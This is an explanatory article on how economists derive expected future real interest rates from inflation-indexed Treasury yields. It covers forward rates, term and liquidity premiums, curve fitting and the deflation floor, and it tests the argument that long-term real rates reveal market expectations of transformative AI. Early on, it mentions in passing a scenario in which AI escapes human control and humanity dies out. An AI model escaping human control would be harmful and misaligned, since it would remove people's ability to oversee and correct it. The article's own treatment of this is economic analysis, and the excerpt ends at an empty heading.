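# Extracting expected future real short rates from inflation-indexed and long-dated bond yields

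## What is being measured, and why does the AI argument need it?

A real interest rate is the return on lending after subtracting inflation. If a loan pays a nominal rate of 5% over a year in which prices rise by 3%, the real rate is about 2%, meaning the lender can buy about 2% more at the end of the year than at the start. The governments of the United States, Britain and several other countries sell indexed bonds, whose payments rise with a consumer price index, so a buyer locks in a real return rather than a nominal one. Investors trade these bonds every day, with repayment dates up to thirty years away in the US and later in Britain. Economists use the prices to work out what real interest rates investors expect in later decades. Central banks want this information as a benchmark for policy, and finance ministries want it because real rates affect how much debt a state can carry.

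Since 2023, some economists have also wanted to use expected future real short rates to find out whether investors expect AI to transform or destroy the economy.

### The argument from low rates

In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that expecting transformative AI soon would raise long-term real interest rates. Transformative AI here means AI that changes living standards or human survival at least as much as the industrial revolution did. In one outcome they considered, AI does what people want and growth explodes; in the other, AI escapes human control and humanity dies out. People who expect either outcome have less reason to save, since they will soon be rich anyway or will not be alive to spend the money. When people save less, borrowers must pay more for funds, so real rates rise. Economists call this consumption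 smoothing, and its simplest version is r = ρ + σg, where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future (including the chance of dying), g is the growth rate, and σ is how much people dislike uneven consumption over time. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 2% implies a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies a real rate of 31%.

Actual rates were far below that. The US thirty-year real yield ended 2022 at 1.6%, after averaging 0.7% over the year, and in autumn 2021 the British government had sold a fifty-year indexed bond at −2.4%. Chow and his co-authors reasoned that either transformative AI was unlikely within thirty to fifty years, or investors were badly wrong and anyone who knew better could profit by betting that real rates would rise. They thought the evidence was strongest against timelines of ten years or less.

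In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, a paper that followed in November 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish defined the good outcome as world GDP growth above 30% a year and the bad outcome as human extinction. The June 2026 revision keeps the core claim, judging by the summary in the July 2026 revision of Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025). That summary also describes an opposing effect. If AI makes people less sure of their future consumption, they may save more as a precaution, which lowers real rates.

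Whether households and firms really behave this way is a question for economics, but testing the prediction first requires measuring which real rates investors expect, and for when. The 2023 post openly skipped this step. It noted that risk premiums, poor liquidity and quirks in the design of indexed bonds all distort their yields, and that a model could strip these distortions out, but said "here, we will just use the raw rates."

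That shortcut is defensible in the extreme case, because no plausible correction closes the gap between the 31% the theory predicts and the 1.6% the market shows. But the 31% rate applies only if investors are *certain* of explosive growth. If they think it is merely possible, or expect something milder, rates would move much less and the corrections would matter. Halperin conceded a version of this in a March 2026 interview, the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), where he called growth of 5% a year "astounding" but said it would be hard to detect in interest rates. Under the one-line formula, an increase in growth from 2% to 5% adds three percentage points to the real rate, which seems less large given how far real yields have moved since 2021.

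### Yields and dates

The AI argument is about the path of the real short rate, which is the interest rate on very short, safe loans minus expected inflation. That rate might stay ordinary for years and then jump when growth takes off. Investors can't trade the real short rate of 2045 directly, so researchers have to infer what investors expect it to be from the yields on bonds.

The cleanest kind is a zero-coupon yield, the annual return on a bond that makes a single payment, at maturity. A thirty-year zero-coupon yield combines investors' expectations for the whole thirty years, but the AI argument needs their expectations for particular years within that period. Suppose everyone knows that the real short rate will be 2% for twenty years and then 10% for ten. The thirty-year yield is then about 4.6%, the same as if everyone knew the short rate would be 4.6% throughout. The difference between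 these paths matters a great deal to someone asking about AI in the 2040s, who can't learn from the thirty-year yield alone which one investors expected.

The twenty-year yield can distinguish the two paths, since it is 2% on the first and 4.6% on the second. Together, the twenty-year and thirty-year yields imply a forward rate, which is the rate for a future period. On the first path, the forward rate for years twenty-one to thirty is 10%, which is the number needed for the test. In the 2023 paper, real rates rise "at the relevant maturity". This is correct but incomplete, because a maturity is a period that begins today, and the prediction is about a period that begins later.

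A second reason to prefer forward rates is that the business cycle affects them less than it affects long-term yields. Real rates over the next few years mostly reflect the cycle and the central bank's response to it, which is why Chow and colleagues look at long-term rates in their empirical work. But a ten-year yield still includes the next three or four years, so when the central bank fights inflation with high short rates, the yield rises even if expectations for the 2040s haven't changed. A forward rate that starts five or ten years out excludes most of this effect. A common choice is the five-year, five-year forward (5y5y), the rate for the five years that begin five years from now.

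The published figures need some work before they can be used. The U.S. Treasury's *Daily Treasury Rates* (2026) page gives real yields at five, seven, ten, twenty and thirty years, based on Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), the US government's inflation-indexed bonds. These are par yields, not zero-coupon yields. Each is the coupon that would make a new bond of that maturity sell for its face value, so it mixes payments from many dates. Treasury reads the yields off a smooth curve that it fits each day to price quotes (not actual trades) for the most recently auctioned TIPS. This hardly matters for a headline comparison, but it matters more when isolating a single decade.

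Deriving real rates from ordinary nominal bonds, which trade in far larger volumes, requires an estimate of the inflation investors expect over thirty years. According to the 2023 post, that step made much of the older research on real rates uninformative. Subtracting the indexed yield from the nominal one does not recover expected inflation. On 16 November 2026 the ten-year nominal yield was 5.12% and the real yield 2.92%, a gap of 2.20 points. EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026) notes, citing the Federal Reserve, that this gap can reflect risk premiums and the poorer liquidity of TIPS as well as compensation for inflation.

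### What a forward rate contains

Even a perfectly computed forward rate is not a forecast. It breaks down like this:

**observed forward real rate = expected real short rate + real term premium + liquidity premium − convexity effect**

The expected real short rate is what the AI argument is about. Everything else on the right-hand side gets in the way.

The term premium compensates investors for the risk that rates will change. An investor who might have to sell a thirty-year indexed bond after five years may want a higher yield, because the bond's price falls when real rates rise. The premium can also be negative. A pension fund that owes inflation-adjusted payments in thirty years might accept a yield below the short rates it expects, because the bond removes a risk it would otherwise carry.

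The liquidity premium is the extra yield investors demand for holding a bond that is harder to trade than a comparable one. TIPS are harder to trade than ordinary Treasuries, so this premium raises the observed rate even when investors don't expect higher short rates.

The convexity effect is less intuitive. Andrews and Farboodi write the price of a zero-coupon bond as the expected value of a discount factor, then compute the yield from that price. Because the price averages discount factors, the resulting yield differs from the average rate when rates are uncertain. Suppose investors give even odds to a real short rate of 0% or 10% for the next ten years, and ignore risk premiums. The average rate is 5%. A bond paying $1 in ten years is worth $1 in the first case and about 39 cents in the second, so it sells today for about 69 cents, a yield of only 3.7%. The yield is below the average rate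 because the bond is worth more in the low-rate case, which therefore contributes more to the price. The effect is small for ordinary uncertainty about rates in the next few years, but it is large when an investor sees some chance of explosive growth and some chance of nothing much.

The equation is less informative than it looks because it holds by definition: the term premium is whatever remains after the other terms are subtracted. Markets provide only the left-hand side. Each term on the right has to be estimated, and an error in one causes an error in another. If the estimated term premium is half a percentage point too high, the expected short rate will come out half a point too low. Surveys of forecasters offer a partial check, but the standard ones look only about ten years ahead. The equation also assumes that the US government will pay its debts in full, which not everyone accepts.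 Andrews and Farboodi discuss a proposal that good news about AI could lower Treasury yields by making the government's finances look safer.

Economists who specialize in measuring these rates treat raw forward rates with the same caution. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) try to track r-star, the real short rate expected once temporary shocks have passed. They call the 5y5y real yield a simple first approximation, but don't rely on it because its term and liquidity premiums vary over time. Instead, they use four term structure models, which are statistical models that price bonds of all maturities from a few common factors and rule out arbitrage. Not all four remove the liquidity premium, and they describe uncertainty about the choice of model as a serious challenge.

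### Real yields since January 2023

All this matters in practice because real yields have risen substantially since the argument first appeared.

| Monthly average | Ten-year real yield | Thirty-year real yield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | −1.06% | −0.44% |
| January 2023 | 1.29% | 1.42% |
| May 2026 | 2.04% | 2.73% |

The thirty-year column comes from *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026) in FRED, the St. Louis Fed's public database. In the ten-year column, the two earlier figures come from FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2025), and the last comes from *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2026) in ALFRED, FRED's archive.

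The ten-year real yield kept climbing after May. It jumped from 2.63% on 6 November to 2.91% a week later, reached 2.92% on the 16th, and was 2.91% on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). That is more than double the January 2023 level. Between 2003 and 2024, the only monthly average that came close was 2.89% in November 2008, at the depth of the financial crisis, when TIPS were unusually hard to sell. The thirty-year yield had nearly doubled by May 2026. The ten-year yield has risen almost nine-tenths of a point since then, so the May figure may well understate the current thirty-year yield.

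Forward rates rose more than either yield did. If the par yields in the table are treated as zero-coupon yields, the implied real rate for years eleven to thirty rose from about 1.5% in January 2023 to about 3.1% in May 2026. This calculation is crude and the result still includes every premium, but it covers the period that matters for the AI argument.

Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, found that most of the increase in ten-year Treasury yields since late February 2026 had shown up in TIPS yields, so higher inflation expectations are not the main cause of the latest rise. Commentators disagree about how much the rise reflects AI. Halperin described March's thirty-year real rate of 2.75% as the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within historical norms. He attributed the increase since the pandemic mostly to monetary policy and the fight against inflation, and he still saw no sign that investors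 expected 30% growth. A Reuters columnist, also writing in 2026, argued that AI investment and a long productivity surge were helping to push borrowing costs up.

Halperin's claim about 30% growth is well supported, since a real yield near 3% is, for practical purposes, as far from 31% as a yield of 1.6% was. The evidence is less clear for milder scenarios. The thirty-year real yield rose by 3.2 percentage points between November 2021 and May 2026, slightly more than the one-line formula predicts for a permanent jump from 2% growth to 5%. Judging by raw yields alone, this rise could equally reflect investors coming to expect a large AI boom or Halperin's central-bank explanation.

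Estimates that try to remove the premiums and the business cycle have risen much less than the raw yield. Christensen and Rudebusch report that many estimates of r-star have risen by roughly one percentage point since 2020, while the raw thirty-year real yield rose by 2.9 points between December 2020 and December 2025. Part of the difference arises because r-star usually refers to the period five to ten years ahead, while the thirty-year yield covers every year from now on. The rest depends on how much of the rise one assigns to the premiums. Models disagree about the term premium's share even for the ten-year yield in 2026, where the data are best, as EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026) reported in October.

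## How does the price of an indexed bond become a real rate for a future decade?

Disputes about premiums concern how to split a forward rate into parts. The forward rate must first be estimated from the prices of a few dozen bonds, which introduces some error before anyone models a premium.

### What the bond pays

A TIPS pays a fixed coupon rate on principal that rises and falls with the consumer price index (CPI). The rule that launched the program (Federal Register, 1997) defines the adjusted principal as the original amount times an index ratio. That ratio is the reference CPI for the day in question divided by the reference CPI for the day of issue.

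The oldest TIPS still outstanding, a 3⅝% bond issued in April 1998 and due in April 2028, started with a reference CPI of 161.74. By 15 December 2025 the reference CPI had risen to 325.16, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS) Ref CPI and Index Ratios for December 2025* (2025). The index ratio was therefore 2.01, and $1,000 of original principal had grown to $2,010. A semiannual coupon at that ratio is $36.44, compared with $18.13 without indexation.

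The reference CPI is always somewhat out of date. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes each month's CPI in the middle of the following month, so Treasury can't index payments to today's prices. On the first day of a month, the reference CPI equals the CPI of three months earlier. It then moves in equal daily steps and reaches the next month's CPI on the first of the following month. This is how Treasury could publish a ratio for every day of July 2026 on 10 June, using April and May prices, in the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS) Ref CPI and Index Ratios for July 2026* (2026). The usual name for this is a three-month lag. But April's CPI reflects prices across the whole of April, so the effective delay is about two and a half months, the figure that Gürkaynak, Sack and Wright (2008) give in *The TIPS Yield Curve and Inflation Compensation*. (A journal published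 the paper in 2010. It is also the source of the standard real yield curve, described below.)

Because of the indexation lag, a buyer receives compensation for inflation from two and a half months before the purchase to two and a half months before maturity. If inflation has been running at 7% and will be 2% when the bond matures, the buyer earns about 1% in total beyond the quoted real yield. Spread over two years, that is half a percentage point a year, which is too large an error for a useful measurement. Over twenty years, it is 0.05 points a year. Forward rates are affected even less, because recent inflation adds the same total return to both bonds used to calculate them and so cancels out.

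A missing CPI figure can also disrupt indexation temporarily. A lapse in government funding left October 2025 without a CPI, so Treasury calculated a substitute of 325.604 under its offering rules (*Treasury Uses Index Contingency Provisions for Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities*, 2025). The principal repaid on the TIPS that matured on 15 January 2026 depended partly on this number. Bonds due in the 2040s are unaffected because their payments depend on later CPI figures.

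At maturity, Treasury pays the greater of the original principal and the inflation-adjusted principal, according to the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Monthly Reference CPI Numbers and Daily Index Ratios Table (TIPS/CPI Data)*. If prices fall over the life of the bond, the holder still gets the full original principal back, but the coupons have no such protection.

### From prices to a curve

Indexation means that a buyer needs no inflation forecast to value a TIPS. Apart from the lag and the guarantee, every future payment is a known number of today's dollars. Write d(t) for today's price of one such dollar due in t years. Per dollar of adjusted principal, a bond with coupon rate c and n years left costs

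**price = (c/2) × [d(½) + d(1) + … + d(n)] + d(n)**

Each d(t) corresponds to a zero-coupon yield y through d(t) = e^(−t·y), where the yield compounds continuously.

If a bond matured on every payment date, one could solve for the d's one at a time. Suppose coupons are annual, a real dollar due in one year costs 97.5 cents, and a two-year bond with a 3% coupon costs $1. The first coupon is worth 2.9 cents. The other 97.1 cents pay for the $1.03 due in year two, so a real dollar due in two years costs 94.2 cents, which is a zero-coupon yield of 2.96%.

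Actual bonds don't line up like this. Several TIPS mature in some years and none in others, and small quirks move individual prices. TIPS that mature in April tend to yield more than those that mature in January, for example, because Treasury uses a CPI without seasonal adjustment. Solving date by date would turn each quirk into a jump in forward rates. Gürkaynak and colleagues instead assume that the forward rate for a moment n years ahead follows a formula that the economist Lars Svensson proposed in 1994:

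**f(n) = β₀ + β₁e^(−n/τ₁) + β₂(n/τ₁)e^(−n/τ₁) + β₃(n/τ₂)e^(−n/τ₂)**

The six parameters work as follows:

- β₀ is the rate that the curve approaches at very distant horizons.
- β₁ is the gap between the starting point and that distant level, so the curve begins at β₀ + β₁.
- β₂ sets the size of a hump, or of a trough if it is negative.
- τ₁ sets the timing of that hump, which peaks τ₁ years ahead, and the speed at which β₁ fades. With β₂ at 1 and τ₁ at 3, the hump adds at most 0.37 percentage points, three years out.
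- β₃ and τ₂ set the size and timing of a second hump.

The first hump mostly reflects what investors expect from the central bank over the next few years. The second is usually at much longer maturities, where it lets the curve bend downward as the convexity effect grows. An earlier formula without the second hump levelled off too soon to fit bonds of twenty years or more. The TIPS curve uses that earlier formula up to the end of 2003, because too few long TIPS existed before then to locate a second hump.

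A computer fits the curve by trying different parameter values, pricing the TIPS from the resulting d's, and keeping the values that minimize the weighted sum of squared pricing errors. Long bonds get less weight because a small error in their yield makes a large error in their price, so the weighting treats all yield errors roughly equally. The fit excludes TIPS with less than eighteen months left because the indexation lag makes their prices erratic.

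β₀ is an unreliable measure of the market's view of the real rate in the very long run. Gürkaynak, Sack and Wright (2006) had earlier fitted the same formula to ordinary Treasuries in *The U.S. Treasury Yield Curve*. On their example date, 9 May 2006, the best-fitting β₀ was zero, even though the curve fitted the actual bonds well. They explain that forward rates were still sloping down at thirty years, and the US sells no perpetual bonds that could show where they level off. The parameters also sometimes jump from one day to the next while bond prices barely move, because quite different combinations produce nearly the same curve.

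The formula is deliberately smooth, which matters for the AI question. In spring 2005 traders paid extra for a note due in August 2012 because sellers of a futures contract could deliver it cheaply. A more flexible curve would have turned that premium into a swing in forward rates seven years ahead. The 2006 paper justifies ignoring such swings by arguing that it is hard to think of a macroeconomic factor that would cause a brief dip eight years out.

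Transformative AI might be a roughly similar factor, though it would cause a sharp step up in rates rather than a dip. If every investor expected growth to explode in 2041, the formula would spread the resulting jump in rates over many surrounding years. In practice investors would disagree about the date, and each would be unsure of it, so the average expected path would climb gradually and the formula could probably fit it. The formula produces a smooth curve in either case, so a smooth published curve is not evidence that investors expect rates to change smoothly.

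### From two yields to one decade

With zero-coupon yields in hand, the forward rate from year m to year n is

**f(m,n) = (n·yₙ − m·yₘ) / (n − m)**

Suppose the ten-year real yield is 2.7% and the twenty-year is 3.0% (invented numbers, but close to recent ones). The formula gives a real rate of (20 × 3.0 − 10 × 2.7) / 10 = 3.3% for years 10 to 20.

An investor could lock in that rate today. A real dollar due in twenty years costs 54.9 cents, and a real dollar due in ten years costs 76.3 cents. The investor buys one twenty-year dollar and pays for it by selling 0.719 of a ten-year dollar, so the net outlay today is zero. The investor then pays 71.9 real cents in year ten and receives one real dollar in year twenty, which is a real return of 3.3% a year over that decade.

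The formula requires zero-coupon yields, so using par yields introduces a modest error. The rough calculation from May 2026 par yields gave a real forward rate of about 3.1% for years eleven to thirty. Accounting for the coupons raises it to about 3.25%, assuming forward rates are constant within the first ten years and within the next twenty.

Errors in the yields are a larger worry, because the formula multiplies each yield's error by its maturity. If the twenty-year yield is 5 basis points too high and the ten-year yield is 5 too low, the forward rate for years 10 to 20 is (20 × 5 + 10 × 5) / 10 = 15 basis points too high. For the single year from 19 to 20, errors of the same size in the twenty-year and nineteen-year yields make the forward rate 20 × 5 + 19 × 5 = 195 basis points too high, or nearly 2 percentage points.

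| Forward period | Errors of 5 basis points in opposite directions | Independent errors, each typically 5 basis points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years 5 to 10 | 15 | 11 |
| Years 10 to 20 | 15 | 11 |
| Years 20 to 30 | 25 | 18 |
| Years 15 to 20 | 35 | 25 |
| Year 19 to year 20 | 195 | 138 |

An error of five basis points is realistic. Gürkaynak and colleagues report typical errors of a few basis points, with the largest at maturities of two to five years and twenty to thirty years. *The TIPS Liquidity Premium* (Andreasen, Christensen and Riddell, 2017) uses a different model, in which the typical gap between fitted and actual TIPS yields was 14.6 basis points, or 4.9 once the model allowed for how hard each bond is to trade. Both figures come from maturities up to ten years, where TIPS are most plentiful. If the true error is 15 basis points instead of 5, every number in the table triples,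 and the worst case for the 10-to-20-year forward becomes 45 basis points.

An error that affects both yields equally distorts the forward rate far less. If both yields are 5 basis points too high, the forward is also 5 basis points too high, whether it covers a decade or a year. Neighbouring yields on a fitted curve share most of their errors, so the published forward for year 20 won't jump by two percentage points from day to day. But that stability comes from Svensson's formula, and the bonds provide little information about that particular year.

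Gürkaynak and colleagues found that two common factors accounted for 99.6% of the variation in TIPS yields across all maturities from two to twenty years between 2003 and mid-2006. Although their six-parameter formula imposes some of this pattern, as they say of the nominal curve, the nineteen annual yields still don't provide nineteen separate pieces of information about the future.

Ten-year forward rates are therefore precise enough for the AI test, but one-year forward rates are not. An error of 15 basis points, or even 45, in a ten-year forward is small compared with the three percentage points that growth of 5% would add under the one-line formula. An error of 195 basis points in a one-year forward could hide most of that increase, or just as easily create a false alarm in a particular year.

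### How few bonds there are at the far end

Treasury issues ten-year TIPS every January and July, so the newest matures in July 2036. It stopped selling twenty-year TIPS after 2009 and resumed selling thirty-year ones in February 2010. As a result, no TIPS mature between July 2036 and February 2040. After that, Treasury's list for December 2025 has one bond maturing each February.

As of December 2026, the ten-year point on the real yield curve falls just inside that gap. The twenty-year point falls between two bonds, a 1% bond due in February 2046 and a ⅞% bond due in February 2047. If either bond trades at an unusual price, the estimate for the whole decade from 2037 to 2046 shifts. Many people with views on AI timelines would like to know the one-year forward rate for 2038, but no bond matures near that year, so the curve's estimate comes from the formula used to interpolate across the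 gap.

The Federal Reserve's *TIPS Yield Curve and Inflation Compensation* provides the fitted real curve for each day from 1999 and is usually updated weekly. It is a staff research product rather than an official statistic, and the staff sometimes revise it. In July 2022, for example, they re-estimated the figures back to late March. The curve covers maturities from 2 to 20 years. It leaves out shorter maturities because of the indexation lag, and the 20-year limit dates from when the market had 24 TIPS, the last maturing in 2032.

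The nominal curve has extended to thirty years since November 1985, and it is estimated from many more bonds than the indexed curve. This is true even though the staff exclude some securities. The Federal Reserve's *Nominal Yield Curve* explains that they leave out Treasury bills and the two newest issues at each maturity, which trade at a premium because they are so easy to sell.

Published real yields stop at 2046, which is a problem for anyone interested in the late 2040s and the 2050s. Nominal yields continue for another decade but include expected inflation. One option is to evaluate the fitted TIPS formula at thirty years. Gürkaynak and colleagues strongly advise against doing that at horizons where no bonds exist. TIPS now reach thirty years, so the warning doesn't strictly apply, but the estimate would rest on about one bond a year in a range where fitting errors tend to be large.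 The other option is to use Treasury's own thirty-year par yield, which depends heavily on the most recently auctioned bonds. The deflation guarantee is worth the most on those bonds.

### Could AI-driven deflation hide a high real rate?

One objection to the argument from low rates is that TIPS yields may understate expected real returns, because TIPS repay at least their original principal. AI might cut the cost of producing almost everything, and consumer prices might then fall for years. The original principal would then buy more at maturity than it did at issue, but the standard yield calculation assumes that the principal shrinks with the price level. Investors who expected deflation would therefore pay more for TIPS, which would push the quoted yield below the real return they expected.

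TIPS repay at least their original principal, so expected deflation can push their quoted yield below the true real rate. If prices fell 2% a year for ten years, the index ratio on a new ten-year TIPS would end at about 0.82. The holder would receive $100 at maturity instead of the $82 used in the yield calculation. That difference is worth about two percentage points a year, so an investor certain of this deflation would accept a quoted yield lower than the true real rate by about that amount.

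Most TIPS are not new, however, and an older bond has accumulated inflation that deflation would have to reverse before the guarantee paid anything. The ratios in Treasury's December 2025 list show how much:

| TIPS maturing in | Index ratio, 15 December 2025 | Fall in CPI before the guarantee pays | Average fall per year until maturity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2028 | 2.01 | 50% | 26% |
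| February 2040 | 1.50 | 34% | 2.8% |
| February 2046 | 1.37 | 27% | 1.6% |
| February 2052 | 1.17 | 14% | 0.6% |

The guarantee on a new bond also becomes less likely to pay as inflation accumulates. If inflation runs at 2.5% for ten years before AI starts to push prices down, a thirty-year bond issued today will have an index ratio of about 1.28 by then. Prices would have to fall by more than 1.2% a year over the remaining twenty years for the guarantee to pay. It therefore pays only if deflation starts soon or is severe.

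The difference between old and new bonds can also be used to estimate the guarantee's value. In *Pricing Deflation Risk with U.S. Treasury Yields*, Christensen, Lopez and Rudebusch (2012) compared two TIPS that matured three months apart in 2013. One was a ten-year note with years of accumulated inflation, and the other was a new five-year note with almost none. Apart from the guarantee, the notes were close substitutes, so the gap between their yields is a rough market price for it. The economists then valued the guarantee directly, using a model of nominal and real yields in which volatility changes over time.

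In 2008, before Lehman Brothers failed, the model's estimate of the value of the guarantee on a new five-year TIPS was 6.8 basis points of yield. It reached 89 in the panic at the end of that year, averaged 41 in 2009 and fell to 19.5 in 2010. A version of the model with constant volatility gave a peak of almost 80 basis points, while Grishchenko and colleagues estimated only about 10. The yield gap between the two bonds also reflects more than deflation fears. Christensen and colleagues found that a gauge of expected stock-market volatility explained about 65% of its movement, and that poor liquidity contributed too.

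The highest of these figures, at five years in the worst deflation scare since TIPS began, is under one percentage point. An effect of that size could not have reconciled the 1.6% thirty-year yield of late 2022 with a theory that predicts 31%. Recent prices also don't suggest that investors think deflation is likely. In mid-November 2026, the yields on ten-year TIPS and ordinary ten-year Treasuries were 2.2 percentage points apart. If investors were sure of deflation, the two yields would nearly coincide, because a new ten-year TIPS would repay the same dollars as an ordinary ten-year Treasury.

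A small chance of extreme deflation is harder to dismiss. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that consumer prices halve over thirty years. If prices do halve, the guarantee doubles the real value of a new bond's principal. Ignoring coupons and any adjustment for risk, this possibility makes the bond worth 10% more today and lowers its yield by about 0.3 percentage points. The forward formula triples that effect. If older bonds near the twenty-year point are unaffected, the forward rate for years 20 to 30 falls by almost a full percentage point, enough to hide much of the rise in real rates from a milder AI boom.

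For years 10 to 20, the bias is probably upward instead. The ten-year yield comes from fairly new notes, while the twenty-year yield comes from bonds with a ratio near 1.37. Any value in the guarantee therefore lowers the ten-year yield more than the twenty-year yield, which raises the forward rate.

British index-linked gilts offer a further check because they have no such guarantee, though they also follow a different price index. The fifty-year gilt sold in autumn 2021 yielded −2.4%, about two percentage points less than thirty-year TIPS at the time, and the guarantee can't explain that difference.

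## How much of a yield pays for illiquidity and inflation risk?

There are two ways to get from bond yields to a real yield. One starts from TIPS and removes the liquidity premium. The other starts from ordinary Treasuries and removes everything to do with inflation:

**real yield = TIPS yield − liquidity premium**

**real yield = nominal yield − expected inflation − inflation risk premium**

The inflation risk premium is the extra yield that pays holders of nominal bonds for not knowing what inflation will be. The real yield in both equations still includes the real term premium, which takes a different kind of model to remove. Kim, Walsh and Wei (2019), in *Tips from TIPS*, a Federal Reserve research note, use these definitions. Combining the two equations gives a formula for breakeven inflation, the gap between the nominal and TIPS yields:

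**breakeven inflation = expected inflation + inflation risk premium − liquidity premium**

Breakeven inflation is the only one of these four quantities that anyone can look up. It averaged 2.37% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *10-Year Breakeven Inflation Rate* (2026) series. The series' note treats it as expected inflation, ignoring both premiums.

### Why TIPS are harder to sell

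At the end of 2019 investors held $1.5 trillion of TIPS, about 9% of the Treasury's marketable debt. TIPS trade less often than ordinary Treasuries and cost more to trade. The usual measure of this cost is the bid-ask spread, the gap between a dealer's buying and selling prices. Andreasen and colleagues tracked these spreads weekly from May 2011 to December 2016. The spread was around 4 basis points of yield for older five- and ten-year TIPS, compared with about 0.4 basis points for ten-year Treasuries issued in the same years.

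Spreads widen as a TIPS gets older, by about 1 basis point a year for ten-year TIPS and 3 for five-year ones. This is probably because pension funds and insurers buy TIPS to cover inflation-linked obligations and keep them, leaving fewer to trade.

Even a spread of a few basis points can matter, because investors pay it on each trade and the yearly premium has to cover it over the time they hold the bond. If a bond's price falls by 8% when its yield rises by one percentage point, a spread of 4 basis points costs about 0.3% of the price. A buyer who sells after a year needs about 0.3 percentage points of extra yield to make up for this, while one who holds the bond for ten years needs only about 0.03 points a year. The premium therefore depends on how soon the typical buyer expects to sell, which nobody observes directly.

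### Four ways to measure the premium

From 1999 to 2004, ten-year breakeven inflation was almost always lower than the inflation forecasters and households predicted in surveys. If TIPS yields were true real yields, the inflation risk premium would have had to be mostly negative and very volatile, but most other research had found it to be positive and fairly smooth. D'Amico, Kim and Wei (2010), in *Tips from TIPS*, argued that a liquidity premium explained the gap better. TIPS were new, and around 2001 there was talk that the Treasury might stop selling them.

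D'Amico and her co-authors fitted several term structure models to nominal yields, TIPS yields, consumer prices and survey forecasts of interest rates. When they left out the liquidity premium, the estimated ten-year real yield fell from as much as 7% in the early 1990s to about 2% in 2003. This accounted for the whole fall in the nominal yield, implying that investors' long-run inflation expectations had not declined, but surveys from the period show a clear decline. With a liquidity premium included, the models' inflation expectations matched the surveys much better, even though they had not used survey forecasts of inflation to fit the models.

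Kim and colleagues added survey inflation forecasts in their 2019 update, and the Federal Reserve's *Tips from TIPS* (2019) data page describes the resulting premium. Relying on surveys is the weak point of this approach. Andreasen and colleagues note that the investors who set TIPS prices may not expect the same inflation as survey respondents. Any such difference would distort the estimated premiums.

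Abrahams, Adrian and colleagues (2012), in *Decomposing Real and Nominal Yield Curves*, build an index of observable trading conditions in the TIPS market instead of using surveys. They treat the part of yields that moves with the index as the liquidity premium. This premium was large in the first few years of TIPS and again in autumn 2008, when Lehman Brothers failed and its big stock of TIPS came onto the market. Removing the liquidity and inflation risk premiums from breakeven inflation made it a much better predictor of actual inflation between 1999 and 2014, so the estimates probably reflect at least part of the actual premiums.

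The index may still miss part of what makes TIPS unattractive, and that part would then remain in the estimated real yield or inflation risk premium. Kim and colleagues are also concerned that expected inflation five to ten years ahead hardly moves in this model, which they suspect is due to the short sample. Inflation in the model returns to its average in less than five years, so expectations beyond that point can barely change.

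Inflation swaps make it possible to measure the gap without a model. One party pays a fixed rate (the swap rate) and the other pays actual inflation. An investor who buys a TIPS and swaps its inflation payments for fixed ones gets the cash flows of an ordinary Treasury. The swap rate should therefore equal breakeven inflation, but it is nearly always higher. Suppose the TIPS yields 2.9%, the swap rate is 2.5% and breakeven inflation is 2.2%. The package earns 5.4%, while a Treasury with the same payments yields 5.1%.

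*The TIPS-Treasury Bond Puzzle* (Fleckenstein, Longstaff and Lustig, 2014) found that the price of a Treasury bond could differ by more than $20 per $100 of face value from the price of TIPS combined with inflation swaps to match its cash flows. Total mispricing at times exceeded $56 billion, nearly 8% of all TIPS outstanding. The New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2024), has tracked the gap over a longer period.

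This method assumes that swap rates are undistorted, and economists disagree about that. Andreasen and colleagues object that inflation swaps trade rarely and have wide bid-ask spreads. In *Internet Appendix for Default Risk and the Pricing of U.S. Sovereign Bonds*, Dittmar, Hsu and Roussellet count only about 2.2 trades a day but consider the market fairly liquid because its spreads average less than 3 basis points. If dealers charge extra for supplying inflation protection, the swap rate is too high and the gap overstates the TIPS premium.

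Andreasen and colleagues' method compares individual TIPS. Two TIPS of different ages may each pay one inflation-adjusted dollar on the same date, and those dollars should cost the same. If the dollar from the older bond is cheaper, the discount reflects how hard the bond will be to sell. With enough comparisons, the economists can estimate the illiquidity premium without surveys, swaps or an index of trading conditions. But the method depends on differences between bonds. If investors demanded the same extra yield on every TIPS, whatever its age, the estimated real rate would be too high.

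| Method | Data | Liquidity premium (basis points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survey-anchored model (Federal Reserve) | Ten-year TIPS, 1999–2018 | Near 100 until 2003; near 0 from 2005, apart from a spike in 2008–09 |
| Swaps and matched bonds (Fleckenstein and colleagues) | 29 pairs of bonds, 2004–2009 | 54.5 on average; over 200 for some pairs |
| Swaps and breakeven rates (Liberty Street Economics) | Five-year maturity, 2004–2024 | About 30 on average |
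| Individual TIPS prices (Andreasen and colleagues) | Maturities up to ten years, to 2013 | 34 on average, with a standard deviation of 30 |

The swap gap and the bond-price estimate agree closely over time as well as on average, which is encouraging because they rest on quite different assumptions. The survey-anchored estimate is lower in recent years, and the inflation risk premium may be the reason. A given breakeven rate and inflation forecast determine only the difference between the inflation risk premium and the liquidity premium, so a lower estimate of one requires a lower estimate of the other.

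In a calm market, a reasonable guess for the premium in the ten-year yield is 30 basis points, though it could be zero. In a panic, the premium can be several times larger.

Most of these estimates stop at ten years, so correcting a forward rate for the 2040s requires extrapolating the premium. If the premium is 30 basis points at ten years and 40 at twenty, it raises the forward rate for years 10 to 20 by (20 × 40 − 10 × 30) / 10 = 50 basis points.

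### Which price is wrong?

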